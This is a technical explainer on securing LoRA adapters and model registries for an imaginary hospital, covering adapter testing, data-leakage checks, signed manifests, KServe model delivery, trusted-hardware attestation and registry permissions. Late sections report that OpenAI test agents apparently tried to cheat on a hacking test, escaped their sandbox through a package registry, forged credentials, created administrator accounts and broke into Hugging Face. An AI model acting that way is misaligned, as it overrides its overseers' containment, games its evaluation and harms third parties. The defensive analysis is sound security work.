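A public hub cannot test every combination of adapters. With 10,000 adapters, there are 49,995,000 possible pairs and about 167 billion groups of three. A private registry has a much easier task because it can forbid most combinations. If the hospital has 20 adapters, it has 190 possible pairs but may need only three. It can test those three and configure its servers to refuse the others.

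Adapters from honest sources need the same tests. Ding's coding adapter contained no attack, yet it raised Llama 3's rate of harmful answers on HarmBench from 5.6% to 16.0%. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) also found in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* that training on entirely harmless examples can weaken a model's safety behaviour. The hospital should therefore check that its model still refuses dangerous requests after adding an adapter trained only on its own notes.

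### What an adapter can reveal about its training data

Training adjusts an adapter's numbers to make the training text more probable, so the finished adapter contains some information about that text. Someone who obtains the hospital's adapter can download the public base model and run it with and without the adapter. For any sentence x, they can calculate

log P(x | base model and adapter) − log P(x | base model)

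which measures how much the adapter raised the sentence's probability. Suppose the thief tries a sentence saying that a named patient has HIV. If the adapter raises its probability much more than that of the same sentence with other names, the sentence may well have been in the training notes. The thief can also give the model the opening of a typical note and see whether it continues with real details.

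How much an adapter reveals depends on how often a detail appears in the notes, how long the training lasts and how many parameters the adapter has. The hospital can test for this by adding an invented note to the training data that gives a fictional patient a random six-digit record number. After training, a reviewer ranks the million possible numbers by the probability the model gives each one in that sentence. If the adapter has not memorised the invented number, its rank is random, and it has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being in the top ten. If it is in the top ten, the adapter could probably leak equally rare details about real patients. The team should then remove more identifying details from the notes, or train for less time, and repeat the test. A rank outside the top ten is only weak reassurance, because details that appear in many notes are easier to memorise than a number that appears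 once.

Merging the adapter into the base model does not hide it. If the hospital gives another clinic the merged weights, the clinic can subtract the public base model:

(W + sBA) − W = sBA

This recovers everything the adapter changed, apart from rounding errors. A private base model has the opposite problem. *LoREnc* (Ahn, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) cites an attack that recovers a base model's original weights from a collection of its fine-tuned versions. The paper's own defence keeps the keys for restoring the weights in protected hardware.

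The hospital should restrict access to the adapter as tightly as access to the notes. At 10 MB, it can be sent as an email attachment, so an alarm for unusually large downloads would not catch its theft. If the hospital later has to delete a patient's notes, the data team would have to train a new adapter, because removing the notes from the training set will not remove their influence from the existing one.

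### What the adapter's record should contain

The adapter's record has to describe the whole combination that the reviewers tested. For the imaginary hospital, it might look like this:

| Field | Entry for the hospital's adapter |
|---|---|
| Adapter digest | SHA-256 of a manifest that lists the adapter's weights and configuration file |
| Base model digest | SHA-256 of the manifest for the exact version that the servers run |
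| Training data | Reference number of the stored set of notes, and the name of the person who authorised its use |
| Permitted combinations | This base model, with no other adapter, at a scaling factor of 1 |
| Tests on the combined model | Accuracy of summaries, refusal of harmful requests and memorisation of invented details |
| Access | The same restrictions as patient notes |
| Approval | Summarising notes only, with the approver's name and the date |

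The training data entry is a reference to the notes, because copying them into the registry would expose them to more people. The hospital can also use the reference to find every adapter affected by an error in the notes or a request to delete some of them.

To make the permitted combination enforceable, the hospital can create a short manifest that lists the digests of the base model, adapter and chat template, along with the scaling factor. A reviewer signs the manifest after testing the combination. If the data team later replaces the base model with a 4-bit version, the adapter's digest stays the same, but the combination no longer matches the manifest. The new combination then needs its own tests and signature, even if reviewers have already approved the adapter and the 4-bit model separately.

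### Adapters loaded while the server is running

Serving software can undermine this record by letting people add adapters after the server has started. vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models, can load adapters at start-up or later through a dedicated endpoint. vLLM's security guide warns that this endpoint can alter the model's behaviour. The endpoint is available only if the operator starts the server with `--enable-lora` and sets `VLLM_ALLOW_RUNTIME_LORA_UPDATING` to True. The documentation advises against using this feature in production except in an isolated, fully trusted environment.

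If the hospital leaves the endpoint open, anyone who can reach it may be able to add an adapter that no reviewer has seen. The base model's files will still match their approved digests, so checking the base model alone won't detect the new adapter. Applications request adapters by name, so an intruder could replace the approved adapter with a malicious one of the same name, and the applications would keep working without any change to their settings.

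Other software may require the operator to turn on run-time loading. AIBrix's *Lora Dynamic Loading* lists the vLLM setting as a prerequisite for its adapter controller, which takes adapters from Hugging Face or cloud storage. According to NVIDIA's *LoRA Adapters*, its Dynamo serving system can load adapters at run time from a local folder, cloud storage or Hugging Face. A firewall that blocks only Hugging Face leaves the other sources available, so an employee could still put an unreviewed adapter in a shared folder or storage account inside the hospital and tell the server to load it.

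An API key, which acts as a password for the server, is only a partial solution. vLLM's guide lists the endpoint for loading adapters alongside those for ordinary requests, so an application with a key for requesting summaries may also be able to load adapters. The guide lists other endpoints that require no key.

The simplest protection is to leave run-time loading off and have the server load one approved combination of base model and adapter from the registry when it starts. Changing the adapter then requires a restart, a minor inconvenience for a hospital with a few adapters. A company with hundreds of customers, each with its own adapter, may need run-time loading. It can block direct access to the endpoint and put a small program in front of it that accepts only digests on the approved list for that base model.

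Either arrangement works only if the combinations that run are the ones the reviewers tested. In some systems, nobody can guarantee this. *LoRA on the Go* (2025) describes a method that selects 20 adapters for each input and weights them according to that input. A library of 100 adapters contains about 5 × 10²⁰ possible sets of 20, before counting the different weights. The study found stable performance on ordinary benchmarks, but those benchmarks would not detect a pair of adapters like Ding's. The hospital's approvals apply only if it fixes the combination before the server starts and then confirms that the server has loaded it.

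## How the server confirms that it loads the approved model

A server can load the wrong files even when the registry holds the right ones under a valid signature. Suppose the imaginary hospital runs its summary model on Kubernetes with KServe, an open-source platform for serving models. For each server, KServe creates a pod, a group of containers that run on one machine and can share files. Kubernetes lets the hospital inspect each pod's specification before the pod is created and refuse any pod that breaks a rule, for example by naming an unsigned container image. This deployment check is separate from the review that admits a model to the registry.

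In KServe's usual arrangement, none of those images contains the model. After the pod passes the check, a small program called the storage initializer downloads the model from an address such as s3://hospital-models/note-summary. The deployment check can inspect the address but not the files that the initializer will download. If the check passes at 9:00 and someone with write access to the storage replaces the weights at 9:01, a download at 9:02 will fetch the replacement. The initializer also downloads the model again for every pod the hospital adds at busy times, so two pods with identical specifications could run different models.

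### Four ways to deliver a model

In the July 2026 study *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, Georgii Kliukovkin compares four ways of getting a model to a KServe server. He wrote the code for two of them and released his test scripts and data so others can repeat the measurements.

| Delivery path | Who pulls the files | Does the machine keep a copy for later pods? | Can a deployment check tie the reference to the files? |
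|---|---|---|---|
| Download from cloud storage or a hub | Storage initializer | No | No |
| Modelcar | Container runtime | Yes | Yes, if the reference is a digest |
| Image volume | Kubernetes, through the container runtime | Yes | Yes, if the reference is a digest |
| Initializer pull from a container registry | Storage initializer | No | No |

A modelcar is a container image that holds the model and runs beside the server for as long as the server does. With an image volume, Kubernetes attaches the image's contents to the pod as a read-only folder, so no extra container has to run. The design document, Kubernetes' *KEP-4639*, gives model weights as one reason for the feature, since it lets engineers package a model separately from the program that runs it. Image volumes were experimental when Kubernetes (2024) described how to use them, and became stable in version 1.36.

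The example in that description identifies the image by a tag, "v1", and sets Kubernetes to download it only if the machine has no copy. If someone moved the tag to another image, a machine with an old copy would keep using it while a new machine downloaded different files. Setting Kubernetes to check for a new version every time would spread the change to both machines. The hospital should use the digest, which prevents both problems.

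If the specification includes a digest, a deployment check can verify the signature on that digest, and the container runtime will then deliver the matching files. However, Kliukovkin notes that the usual checking tools, Kyverno and Sigstore's policy-controller, need extra configuration before they check image volumes. The hospital should try to deploy an unsigned model as an image volume and confirm that Kubernetes refuses it.

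The fourth path is not safe, although it can look safe because the model comes from a container registry, where everything has a digest. The storage initializer downloads the model, and its instructions appear in the specification as ordinary text that image checkers do not examine. A deployment check could look up which files the address points to, but the address might point to different files by the time the download starts.

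KServe had merged the image volume path into its code by July 2026. The initializer pull was still under review.

### Start-up times

The time each path takes also matters for security, because engineers may be tempted to bypass a safe path that is slow. Kliukovkin measured how long a new server took to return its first prediction. His test sizes included 14 GB, the same size as the hospital's base model, and 140 GB, about the size of a model with 70 billion weights.

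| Path | 14 GB, first start | 14 GB, later start | 140 GB, first start | 140 GB, later start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image volume | 7.4 minutes | 11.4 seconds | 76.4 minutes | 11.7 seconds |
| Modelcar | 6.1 minutes | 15.2 seconds | 76.7 minutes | 15.8 seconds |
| Download from storage | 2.3 minutes | 2.1 minutes | 38.6 minutes | 40.7 minutes |

Later starts are fast with an image volume or modelcar because the machine already has the files. The first start is slow because the container runtime writes the image to disk and then unpacks it, so it processes all the data twice. For the hospital's model, the image volume adds about five minutes to the first start and saves nearly two minutes on each later one, so it saves time overall by the third restart on the same machine. For a 140 GB model, it does so by the first restart.

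These times come from one machine with a fairly slow disk and a local network. The test files were mostly random data around a tiny real model, so the times don't include loading a large language model into a graphics processor (GPU). The difference between the paths should carry over to other hardware better than the times themselves.

KServe 0.14 introduced an experimental model cache that lets hospitals that prefer cloud storage avoid repeated downloads. *Announcing KServe v0.18* (Spolti, 2026) lists a newer form of the cache that applies to a single namespace, or section of a cluster. Kliukovkin did not test the cache. Any record that a cached model has passed verification should refer to the model's digest, not its address.

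### Checking files as they arrive

If the storage initializer downloads the model, it is also the best place to check the files. Kliukovkin has proposed that KServe add this check. The server's specification would contain the expected digest, a rule about who must have signed the model, or both. Before the model server starts, the initializer would check the downloaded files against these, using the OpenSSF signature format.

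The time that hashing adds depends on when the initializer does it. The initializer can hash each piece of the file as it arrives, so the digest is ready when the download ends. In Kliukovkin's tests, this added less than 0.1% to the download time at both 14 GB and 140 GB, because a single processor core computes SHA-256 much faster than the disk and network deliver data. Hashing the finished file in a separate pass added 7% at 14 GB and 53% at 140 GB. The larger file did not fit in the machine's 32 GB of memory, so the computer had to read it all from disk again, which took nearly 20 minutes.

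A small drawback of the lower-overhead method is that it checks the bytes received over the network, so it would miss an error that occurred while the computer was writing them to disk. The tests covered only hashing. Verifying a signature adds some time that does not grow with the size of the model, but nobody has yet measured it in KServe.

The proposal has two modes. In "enforce" mode, the server does not start if the digest is wrong, the signature is missing or the verification program crashes. The server has to be this strict because an attacker who controls the storage could otherwise bypass the check by deleting the signature. This strictness also lets the same attacker keep the hospital's summary service offline by damaging one file, but it is safer for doctors to write summaries themselves for a day than to rely on altered ones. In "warn" mode, the server records the problem and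 starts anyway. This is useful while an organisation is still adding signatures to old models, but it does not stop an attack.

A rule that checks only the signature would accept any model the approved reviewer had ever signed, including a withdrawn version. The proposal therefore also checks the model's name and, where available, its version. In July 2026, the whole design was still under discussion, KServe had merged none of it, and how to require a recent version was an open question.

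In the meantime, the hospital could use the tool described in Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes*. The tool adds a container to the pod to verify the model's signature before the server starts. The hospital would keep the model and its signature in storage that the pod can open as a folder. Kliukovkin points out that the tool does not follow KServe's download addresses and cannot require a particular digest. It also checks only pods that carry a certain label, so the hospital would need a deployment rule that refuses any model server without that label.

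### The interval between check and use

Even a perfect check cannot detect changes made after it runs. Once the initializer verifies the hospital's model, the files stay in a folder that other containers in the same pod may be able to write to. A malicious logging program in the pod could replace the weights before the server opens them, and so could a staff member with permission to run commands inside the pod. KServe gives the server read-only access to the folder, but that does not restrict the other containers.

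Restarts make the interval between checking the model and loading it much longer. If the model server crashes, Kubernetes normally restarts only that container, without rerunning the initializer. The server then loads whatever is in the folder, possibly weeks after the last check.

The same problem can occur within a single program. A loader may read a file, confirm its digest, and then pass the file's location to the software that runs the model, which opens the file again. Li, Ma and Yan (2026), in *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX*, replaced the weights between the two readings, and all 180 of the outputs they compared changed. When the loader instead kept the verified bytes in memory and passed them to the model software, the replacement changed none of the 180 outputs.

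Both loaders rejected files that the researchers had replaced before the check, so the original loader's hashing worked correctly. The safer loader took a median of 6.2 seconds to get the model ready, compared with 5.6 seconds for the other, but the times varied too much between runs to establish a real difference. The model's files totaled only about 390 MB. Holding the hospital's 14 GB in memory during loading would require a larger machine.

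Another solution is to prevent anyone from changing the files. When Li and colleagues put the model in a read-only system image, all 24 attempts to write to it failed, and the two loaders gave identical outputs. An image volume gives the hospital much the same protection without a new loader, provided nobody can alter the copy on the host machine.

### Checking weights in GPU memory

Large models usually run on GPUs, and the last point at which software can check the weights is after they reach the GPU's memory. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) describes a system that checks them there. It was designed partly for machines that copy data directly from storage to the GPU, where a check on the main processor would require sending the data through that processor first.

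An ordinary hash processes a file in order, since each step needs the result of the one before. This is slow on a GPU, which is fast only when it can do thousands of calculations at once. Sentry divides the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes, hashes the blocks in parallel and combines the results in a Merkle tree, the same structure that transparency logs use. The root of the tree serves as the model's digest, which Sentry then checks against a signed list.

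Loading software scatters a model's layers around the GPU's memory. Gathering them into one place before hashing would need room for a second copy of the model, another 8.6 GB for the largest model tested. Gan and Ghodsi instead gave each calculation a table of where its data was, which reduced the extra memory to 54 MB.

Hashing with SHA-3, a newer hash function, was up to 269 times as fast on the GPU as on the main processor. With SHA-256, which most registries use, the best result on the same GPU was only about 30 times as fast, because modern processors have special instructions for computing SHA-256. The largest model had 1.6 billion weights, less than a quarter as many as the hospital's, and took up to 26 seconds to hash on the main processor.

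Twenty-six seconds matters little when a server has to download its model, since Kliukovkin's results suggest that hashing can happen during the download with almost no overhead. Sentry is more useful when the model is already on a fast local disk and the server reloads it often. It would let the hospital check the weights at every restart, including those that skip the initializer.

To adopt Sentry, reviewers would have to compute and sign a second digest, because Sentry's digest differs from the file's ordinary SHA-256 digest. If the server merges the adapter into the base model while loading the model, reviewers must sign the digest of the merged weights. Sentry runs only on NVIDIA GPUs and does not cover the chat template or the tokenizer, which need their own check. Gan and Ghodsi also assume that the machine running the verification is secure. An intruder who controls the server could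 make it skip the check.

### Releasing a key only to approved software

Trusted hardware addresses that last problem by isolating a program from the rest of the computer, including the operating system and administrators. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* describes three properties of such a protected environment: the operating system cannot read its memory, nobody can use debugging tools to watch or alter what it does, and it can produce a signed document, called an attestation, showing which code it runs.

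Suppose the hospital wants to run its adapter on a rented cloud server without letting the cloud company's staff read it. It could do so as follows:

1. The hospital encrypts the adapter, uploads it to the cloud and keeps the key in a separate key service.
2. The server starts in a protected environment, and the processor records a hash of the software as it loads.
3. The processor signs an attestation that contains the hash.
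4. The key service checks the signature against the hardware maker's certificates and compares the hash with the hospital's list of approved software.
5. If both are correct, the key service sends the key, and the server decrypts the adapter inside protected memory.

Red Hat's *Protecting your intellectual property and AI models using confidential containers* describes the final exchange, in which a key broker releases the key to an agent on the server, and the agent passes it to the protected pod. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* applies the same approach to a whole language model, which the environment downloads as an encrypted container image. If the model uses a GPU, the GPU must also have protected memory. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* requires both the CPU and the GPU to pass attestation before the key service releases a key.

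KServe has merged support for encrypted models, which its storage initializer recognises and decrypts inside the protected environment. Encryption controls who can read the model but does not establish that the hospital's reviewers approved it, so the server still has to verify a signature. Kliukovkin leaves open whether the signature should cover the encrypted file or the decrypted one. The hospital's reviewers test and sign the decrypted files, so its server should verify the signature after decryption.

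Whoever controls the key service and the list of approved software decides which servers can read the adapter. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* assigns that job to a key-release authority and leaves the cluster, machines, firmware and storage to a separate platform operator. If the hospital let the cloud company do both jobs, the company could approve its own altered software and receive the key.

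### A private adapter on Intel TDX

Li and colleagues built a complete service of this kind on Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), a feature of Intel server processors that protects an entire virtual machine. In their design, a cloud company supplies the server, one party owns a private adapter, and another party sends requests. The adapter owner and the requester each verify the server for themselves before sending it anything. A hospital that rented a server for its own adapter would be both the owner and the requester.

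An attacker might try to obtain the key by forwarding a genuine attestation from an approved machine. To prevent this, each party sends the server a random challenge and requires the attestation to include

d = SHA-512(c)

where c combines the challenge, the public key of the current encrypted connection, the session, the party's role, the name of the software and a hash of the boot log. A forwarded attestation would contain the approved machine's connection key instead of the attacker's, and an old one would contain the wrong challenge. The researchers altered details of this kind in 18 ways, and the verification program rejected every one.

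The service started normally three times, and both parties' checks accepted it each time. The researchers then changed the program in one test and the start-up settings in another. The checks rejected both, and neither party sent its secrets. The altered program still reported the approved name, so a check of the name alone would have accepted it. Two altered starts are a small sample, but both tests covered the complete process on real hardware.

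The experiment also checked that the server used the adapter after loading it. Switching the adapter off changed all 144 outputs, and setting its scaling factor to zero gave the same results as switching it off. The hospital could run this test at every start, using little compute and a few invented notes, to catch an adapter that loads without error but has no effect.

Across 400 test conversations, the protected service produced exactly the same text as the model did when run directly. In a separate timing test, requests to the service took 0.94% longer. Both versions ran inside TDX, so this figure measures the time that the surrounding service adds, including the encrypted connection, and does not show how much TDX itself slows a model. The model was small, with 600 million weights, and ran without a GPU.

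The cloud platform failed the strictest version of the check. The strict policy rejected all six attestations it examined because their status was "OutOfDate", meaning that the platform lacked the current security updates. The researchers continued with a policy that accepted this status. A hospital that rents its servers can't install these updates itself, so it might have to accept an outdated platform or find another provider.

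Updates matter because researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from trusted hardware. Some attacks infer data from timing, power use or traces left in shared parts of the processor. Others exploit faults in firmware or require equipment attached to the machine. Manufacturers can fix some of these weaknesses with updates, but physical attacks are harder to prevent. Li and colleagues do not claim to protect against attacks through shared processor components, attempts to take the service offline, or attempts to copy the model's abilities by collecting its answers.

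### Protecting weights on phones and tablets

A model on a phone or tablet is more exposed, because whoever has the device can copy its storage and inspect its memory. Protected areas on these devices may be too small to hold a whole model. LoREnc, the method from Ahn and colleagues, keeps only a small part of the weights in the protected area.

LoREnc splits each of the base model's weight matrices into a low-rank part, L, which has the largest effect on the output, and a remainder. The device stores only the remainder. The owner adds L to each authorised adapter, then removes the most important part of the combined adapter and keeps it as a key in protected hardware. The calculation with the key gives the same result as the original model and adapter, but the model is nearly useless without it. When the researchers ran the protected version of GPT-2, an early language model, by itself,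 it repeated the same letter and quotation mark.

LoREnc added less than 1% overhead. On a commercial smartphone, one section of an image generator took 0.463 seconds instead of 0.462. But LoREnc is weaker than ordinary encryption, since most of the weights remain readable and an attacker can try to repair the model. When the researchers retrained the protected image generator on 100,000 examples, it regained about three-quarters of the score it had lost for matching images to their descriptions. They claim only practical resistance to such attempts, and their claim doesn't cover leaked keys or physical attacks on the hardware.

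LoREnc suits a company that wants to keep its base model secret. The hospital's base model is public, so an attacker could download the original instead of repairing the protected copy. The hospital needs to protect what its adapter reveals about patients, but the paper's tests measure how well an attacker can restore the base model. It is safer for a ward tablet to send requests to a server in the hospital than to store the adapter.

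### What the server's checks assume

KServe's proposed verification works only if the deployment specification is trustworthy. Someone who can edit the specification can replace the expected digest or remove the check, and the server will then load another model without warning. The verification also depends on a trustworthy host machine, since a person with full control of the host could alter the verification program. At the hospital, the same few administrators probably have both kinds of access.

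Trusted hardware protects the adapter from an administrator who changes the server's software. The new software's hash is not on the approved list, so the administrator will not receive the key. But the administrator could start an ordinary server with a different public model, which needs no key, and give it the old server's network address. The doctors' software would then send patient notes to the wrong model, unless it verified the server's attestation before every connection, as the client did in the TDX experiment.

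With that check in place, the hospital no longer has to trust the cloud company's administrators to keep the notes secret, but it does have to trust the processor's manufacturer. A flaw in the chip or a stolen signing key could let an unapproved machine produce an attestation that the hospital can't distinguish from a genuine one.

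## Who can read or change what the registry holds

The imaginary hospital's servers check each model against the registry's approval records, so someone who can change both the files and the records can get a malicious model accepted. Someone with only read access cannot alter the doctors' summaries but can steal the adapter and search it for traces of patient notes.

### Which rights to separate

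Registry software often combines several powers in a single "write" permission. The hospital should separate them, because the damage someone can do with a stolen account depends on which of these powers it has.

| Right | Who needs it at the hospital | What an attacker gains from this right alone |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Model servers and reviewers | A copy of the adapter (the base model is public anyway) |
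| Upload | The data team and the quarantined computer | A malicious version in the registry, which no server will load until someone approves it |
| Approve | Reviewers | Approval of an unsuitable model already in the registry, such as one that failed its tests |
| Move a version pointer | Staff who release updates | A return to any older approved version, including one with a known fault |
| Delete | One or two administrators | An outage, and the loss of evidence about an earlier attack |

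An attacker with both upload and approval rights can make the servers load anything. The upload right alone is enough if it allows overwriting an existing version and the servers don't check digests, so uploading should only create new versions.

Two-person approval makes a single stolen account much less useful. The registry marks a model as approved only after two reviewers, neither of whom uploaded it, have confirmed its digest. The same rule has to cover changes to permissions. Otherwise an administrator could switch off two-person approval, approve a model alone and switch it back on. Withdrawing a model should need only one person, since a mistaken withdrawal causes a delay while a slow one may harm patients.

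The hospital can also have staff upload and test models in one registry and keep production copies in a second. Once a model has both approvals, a small program copies it to the second registry, where no member of the data team has an account. A thief with a data scientist's password can damage work in progress but can't change the files that the servers load. Some cloud storage has a write-once setting that stops even administrators from overwriting or deleting a file for a fixed period.

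### Credentials that leak

An attacker who finds a working password or access token doesn't need to defeat any of these protections. In November 2025 the cloud security company Wiz published a study of companies on the Forbes AI 50, a list of leading private AI firms. Infosecurity Magazine's *65% of Leading AI Companies Found With Verified Secrets Leaks* reports that Wiz examined 50 firms and found that 65% had exposed genuine credentials on GitHub. CyberMaterial's *Forbes AI 50 Firms Leak Secrets* (2025) gives the figure as 65% of the firms with a detectable presence on GitHub, which is probably correct because 65% of 50 is not a whole number.

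SecurityWeek's *Many Forbes AI 50 Companies Leak Secrets on GitHub* reports that Wiz looked in places the usual automated scans often miss. It searched each project's full history and its forks (copies made by other users), including deleted ones. When a programmer removes a password from a file, it stays in the project's history, where anyone can still read it. One firm with 14 members and no public repositories of its own had leaked credentials, while another with 60 public repositories apparently had not.

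TechNadu's *Two-Thirds of Top AI 50 Companies Leaked Sensitive Data on GitHub* reports that a leaked Hugging Face token gave access to about 1,000 private models, and that the company dealt with the leak promptly. A stranger could have reached those models, though there is no report that anyone did. The study's 65% figure covers every kind of credential, so we cannot tell from it how many of the firms exposed their models.

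Attackers use exposed access tokens. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, one agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a single public dataset, confirmed that the accounts could write to the hub, and shared the credentials with other agents.

Short-lived credentials make a leak less harmful. When one of the hospital's servers starts, it can prove its identity to the registry and receive a token that lasts 15 minutes and can read only the summary model. If the token ends up in a log or a GitHub project, it will almost certainly have expired before anyone finds it. The hospital should also give each server its own identity. OpenAI gave many of its test programs the same login for its package registry, which made that login widely available and hard to trace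 to one user.

Short-lived tokens do not help against an intruder who controls the server, because the server can keep requesting new ones. They also do not help if someone steals the key that the registry uses to sign tokens. On 19 July, agents in a separate OpenAI test found signing material that earlier agents had left in the registry's cache and used it to make themselves new administrator credentials. The hospital should keep its signing key in dedicated hardware and replace it after any suspected intrusion.

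### Flaws in registry software

Permissions also depend on the software that enforces them. MLflow has had serious flaws, including one publicly listed as CVE-2023-1177. According to MLflow's advisory, anyone who could send requests to a server older than version 2.2.1 might be able to read files on the machine, unless a firewall or login protected the server. Those files could include the keys to the storage that holds the models. Version 2.2.1 fixed the flaw. Databricks' managed version of MLflow did not use the affected commands.

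A newer entry, CVE-2026-2635, concerns the default administrator password in MLflow's optional login feature. Anyone who knows the default can take over a server whose operator never changed it. The hospital should set its own password before connecting the server to the network, whichever version it installs.

The most serious recent case involves Artifactory, a general artifact manager made by JFrog. On 28 August 2026 the company disclosed CVE-2026-82329, a vulnerability it rates as critical. Under the default configuration, an attacker who can reach the server over the network may become an administrator without logging in. JFrog had already protected its own cloud service, but organisations that run Artifactory themselves had to install an update or apply a temporary workaround.

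They had little time to do so, as SecurityWeek reports that attackers began exploiting the flaw within days of its publication. The Canadian Cyber Centre's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026) notes that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added the flaw to its list of exploited flaws on 2 September. On 11 September CISA added two more Artifactory flaws, which JFrog had published in July and August.

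Other flaws broke the separation between particular rights:

| Flaw | Access the attacker needs | Possible consequence | Affected versions or remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLflow, CVE-2023-1177 | Network access to an unprotected server | Reading files on the server | Before 2.2.1 |
| MLflow, CVE-2026-2635 | Network access to a server with the default password | Administrator rights | Set a new password |
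| Artifactory, CVE-2026-82329 | Network access, no login | Administrator rights | Fixed in 7.111.21, 7.117.28, 7.125.20, 7.133.29, 7.146.38 and 7.161.20 |
| Artifactory, CVE-2026-69105 | No login | Untrusted packages in the cache | 7.161.0 to 7.161.16 |
| Artifactory, CVE-2026-68754 | Permission to publish but not to delete | Changes to protected packages | Before 7.146.35, and 7.161.0 to 7.161.16 |
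| Artifactory, CVE-2026-66375 | An account with few rights | Permanent loss of protected internal records | Before 7.146.35, and 7.161.0 to 7.161.16 |

A hospital that updated to 7.133.29 would have the fix for the critical flaw but would still be in the version range JFrog lists for the last two flaws. Updating to 7.146.38 or 7.161.20 would take it out of every range in the table.

Severity ratings need the same care. JFrog rates CVE-2026-66384 as medium and says it lets a logged-in user write data outside the intended part of the cache. OpenAI's agents used that flaw to store their own container image under the name of a trusted one in OpenAI's registry. Any machine that requested the trusted image by name could have received the agents' image instead, though OpenAI found no evidence that this happened. If the hospital kept its models in the same kind of store, an attacker might be able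 to replace one similarly, but a server that requested the model by digest would reject the substitute.

JFrog lists 43 Artifactory flaws published between 27 July and 28 August 2026, compared with 20 in the previous four and a half years. The increase probably came more from a closer search after the OpenAI incident than from a sudden decline in the software. It suggests that many of the flaws had been there for some time, and registries that have had less scrutiny may have as many.

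An update does not remove an intruder who got in earlier. When OpenAI cleaned up its own registry, it had to remove 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. After patching a flaw of this kind, the hospital should check for unfamiliar accounts, replace its keys and recompute the digest of every stored model.

### How a registry became the way out

Artifactory was also the agents' route to the internet. OpenAI's test environment was meant to keep them offline, but it let them install software packages through an Artifactory server that could contact outside sites. On 5 July OpenAI shut down the server after finding that agents had taken it over. It blocked the flaws it knew about and resumed the tests two days later. On 8 July agents again reached the internet through the package registry, using a previously unknown flaw.

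An artifact manager that mirrors a public hub has the same two connections, one to the internet and one to internal machines, so the hospital should put its mirror on the quarantined side of the network. The production registry needs no internet connection, since approved models can reach it from the quarantined side. An intruder who took over the production registry would still need another way to get the adapter out.

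### What the July intrusion reached at Hugging Face

The agents appear to have been trying to cheat on their test. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions and went looking for them. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own code on 41 of the servers that process datasets for the site and gained full control of at least one production machine. The companies' published accounts differ only in detail.

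| Material | What the agents read or copied | What they changed |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's own source code | Four private repositories | One private repository, in a proposed change that never reached production |
| Customers' private datasets | Files and rows from a small number of datasets, apparently related to hacking tests | No reported changes |
| Customers' private models | None reported | None reported |
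| Public models | Already open to anyone | No evidence of tampering |
| Hugging Face's credentials | Keys for cloud services, code storage, the internal network and staff messaging | Hugging Face replaced the affected ones |

The agents therefore read private repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, mentioned a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and said the company was still investigating whether the intrusion had affected customers. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's later timeline, according to which the only customer content affected was five datasets and no other customer-facing models were affected. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports the theft of the four code repositories.

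According to OpenAI's report, an agent used a token forged with Hugging Face's own signing material to download a 731 MB private file from a user's account. The agents took what looked useful for their test, but an intruder with other aims might have been able to use the same method on another customer's repository, such as one that held a hospital's adapter.

The finding that nobody read private models comes mainly from Hugging Face's own investigation, with help from outside specialists. The company reconstructed about 17,600 actions from the logs it could recover. METR and Redwood Research, two independent research groups, published a 91-page analysis in August, but it is not an audit of Hugging Face's storage. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked the two groups to look only at events between 7 and 13 July,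 and their report focuses on how the agents worked together.

### Private repositories on someone else's servers

A private repository on a hosted service is closed to other users, but the host's administrators and anyone who breaks into the host may still be able to read it. A hospital that stores an adapter there could prevent this by encrypting the file and keeping the key, but the host could then neither scan the file nor run it outside trusted hardware.

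Customers also have to consider who owns the host. In September 2026 NVIDIA announced that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion and would keep it an open platform. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) quotes a promise from NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that developers will not have to use the company's technology. More than 200,000 companies use Hugging Face. According to SiliconANGLE, it earns most of its revenue from cloud services, including private versions of the hub.

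The most immediate change is who can see how customers use the site. Axios expects NVIDIA to learn which models are becoming popular and which datasets customers download, and a Forrester analyst quoted by SiliconANGLE makes a similar point. Neither suggests that NVIDIA plans to read private repositories. A company that designs competing chips might still worry that its downloads would reveal which models it is preparing to support. The hospital has less to hide from a chip maker, and it can reveal less by downloading each model once and serving it from its own registry.

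The purchase also concentrates trust in one company. NVIDIA already signs the models in its own catalogue and makes the GPUs whose attestations can control the release of a decryption key. A hospital that used both services and stored its adapter on Hugging Face would depend on NVIDIA for signatures, attestation and storage. Before relying on the host, the hospital should check what its contract allows after a change of owner, keep its own copy of every model and record each copy's digest.

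### Why RAND advised keeping fewer copies

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at the research institute RAND, examines how developers of the most advanced models could prevent theft of their weights. It describes 38 ways to attack such a developer and five levels of security, the highest of which is meant to withstand the most capable states. One of its most urgent recommendations is to centralise all copies of the weights on a small number of systems with strict access controls and monitoring. It also recommends reducing the number of people who can access the weights.

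The reasoning is simple. A copy on a researcher's workstation has its own users and software, and may have no monitoring at all. If each of n copies independently has a probability p of theft in a year, the chance that a thief gets at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 30 copies of the weights each have an independent 1% risk of theft, the chance that at least one is stolen is about 26%. A single central copy could attract more thieves and have a 2% risk, but the weights would still be much safer. In practice the risks are not independent, since one stolen password may open many copies, but that is a further reason to keep copies off ordinary machines.

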